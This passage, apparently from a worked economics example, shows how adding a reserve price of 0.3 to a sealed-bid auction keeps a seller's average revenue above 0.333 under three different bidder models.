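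She could look for a different change that keeps average revenue above 0.333 under all three models. Suppose she keeps the sealed bids and adds a reserve price of 0.3. Solving for the new equilibrium gives an average revenue of 0.387 if the bidders are risk-neutral, 0.341 if they have square-root utility, and 0.360 if they are risk-neutral with common values. The largest possible gain is smaller than with open bidding, but she would gain under every model, so she doesn't need to know which is right.
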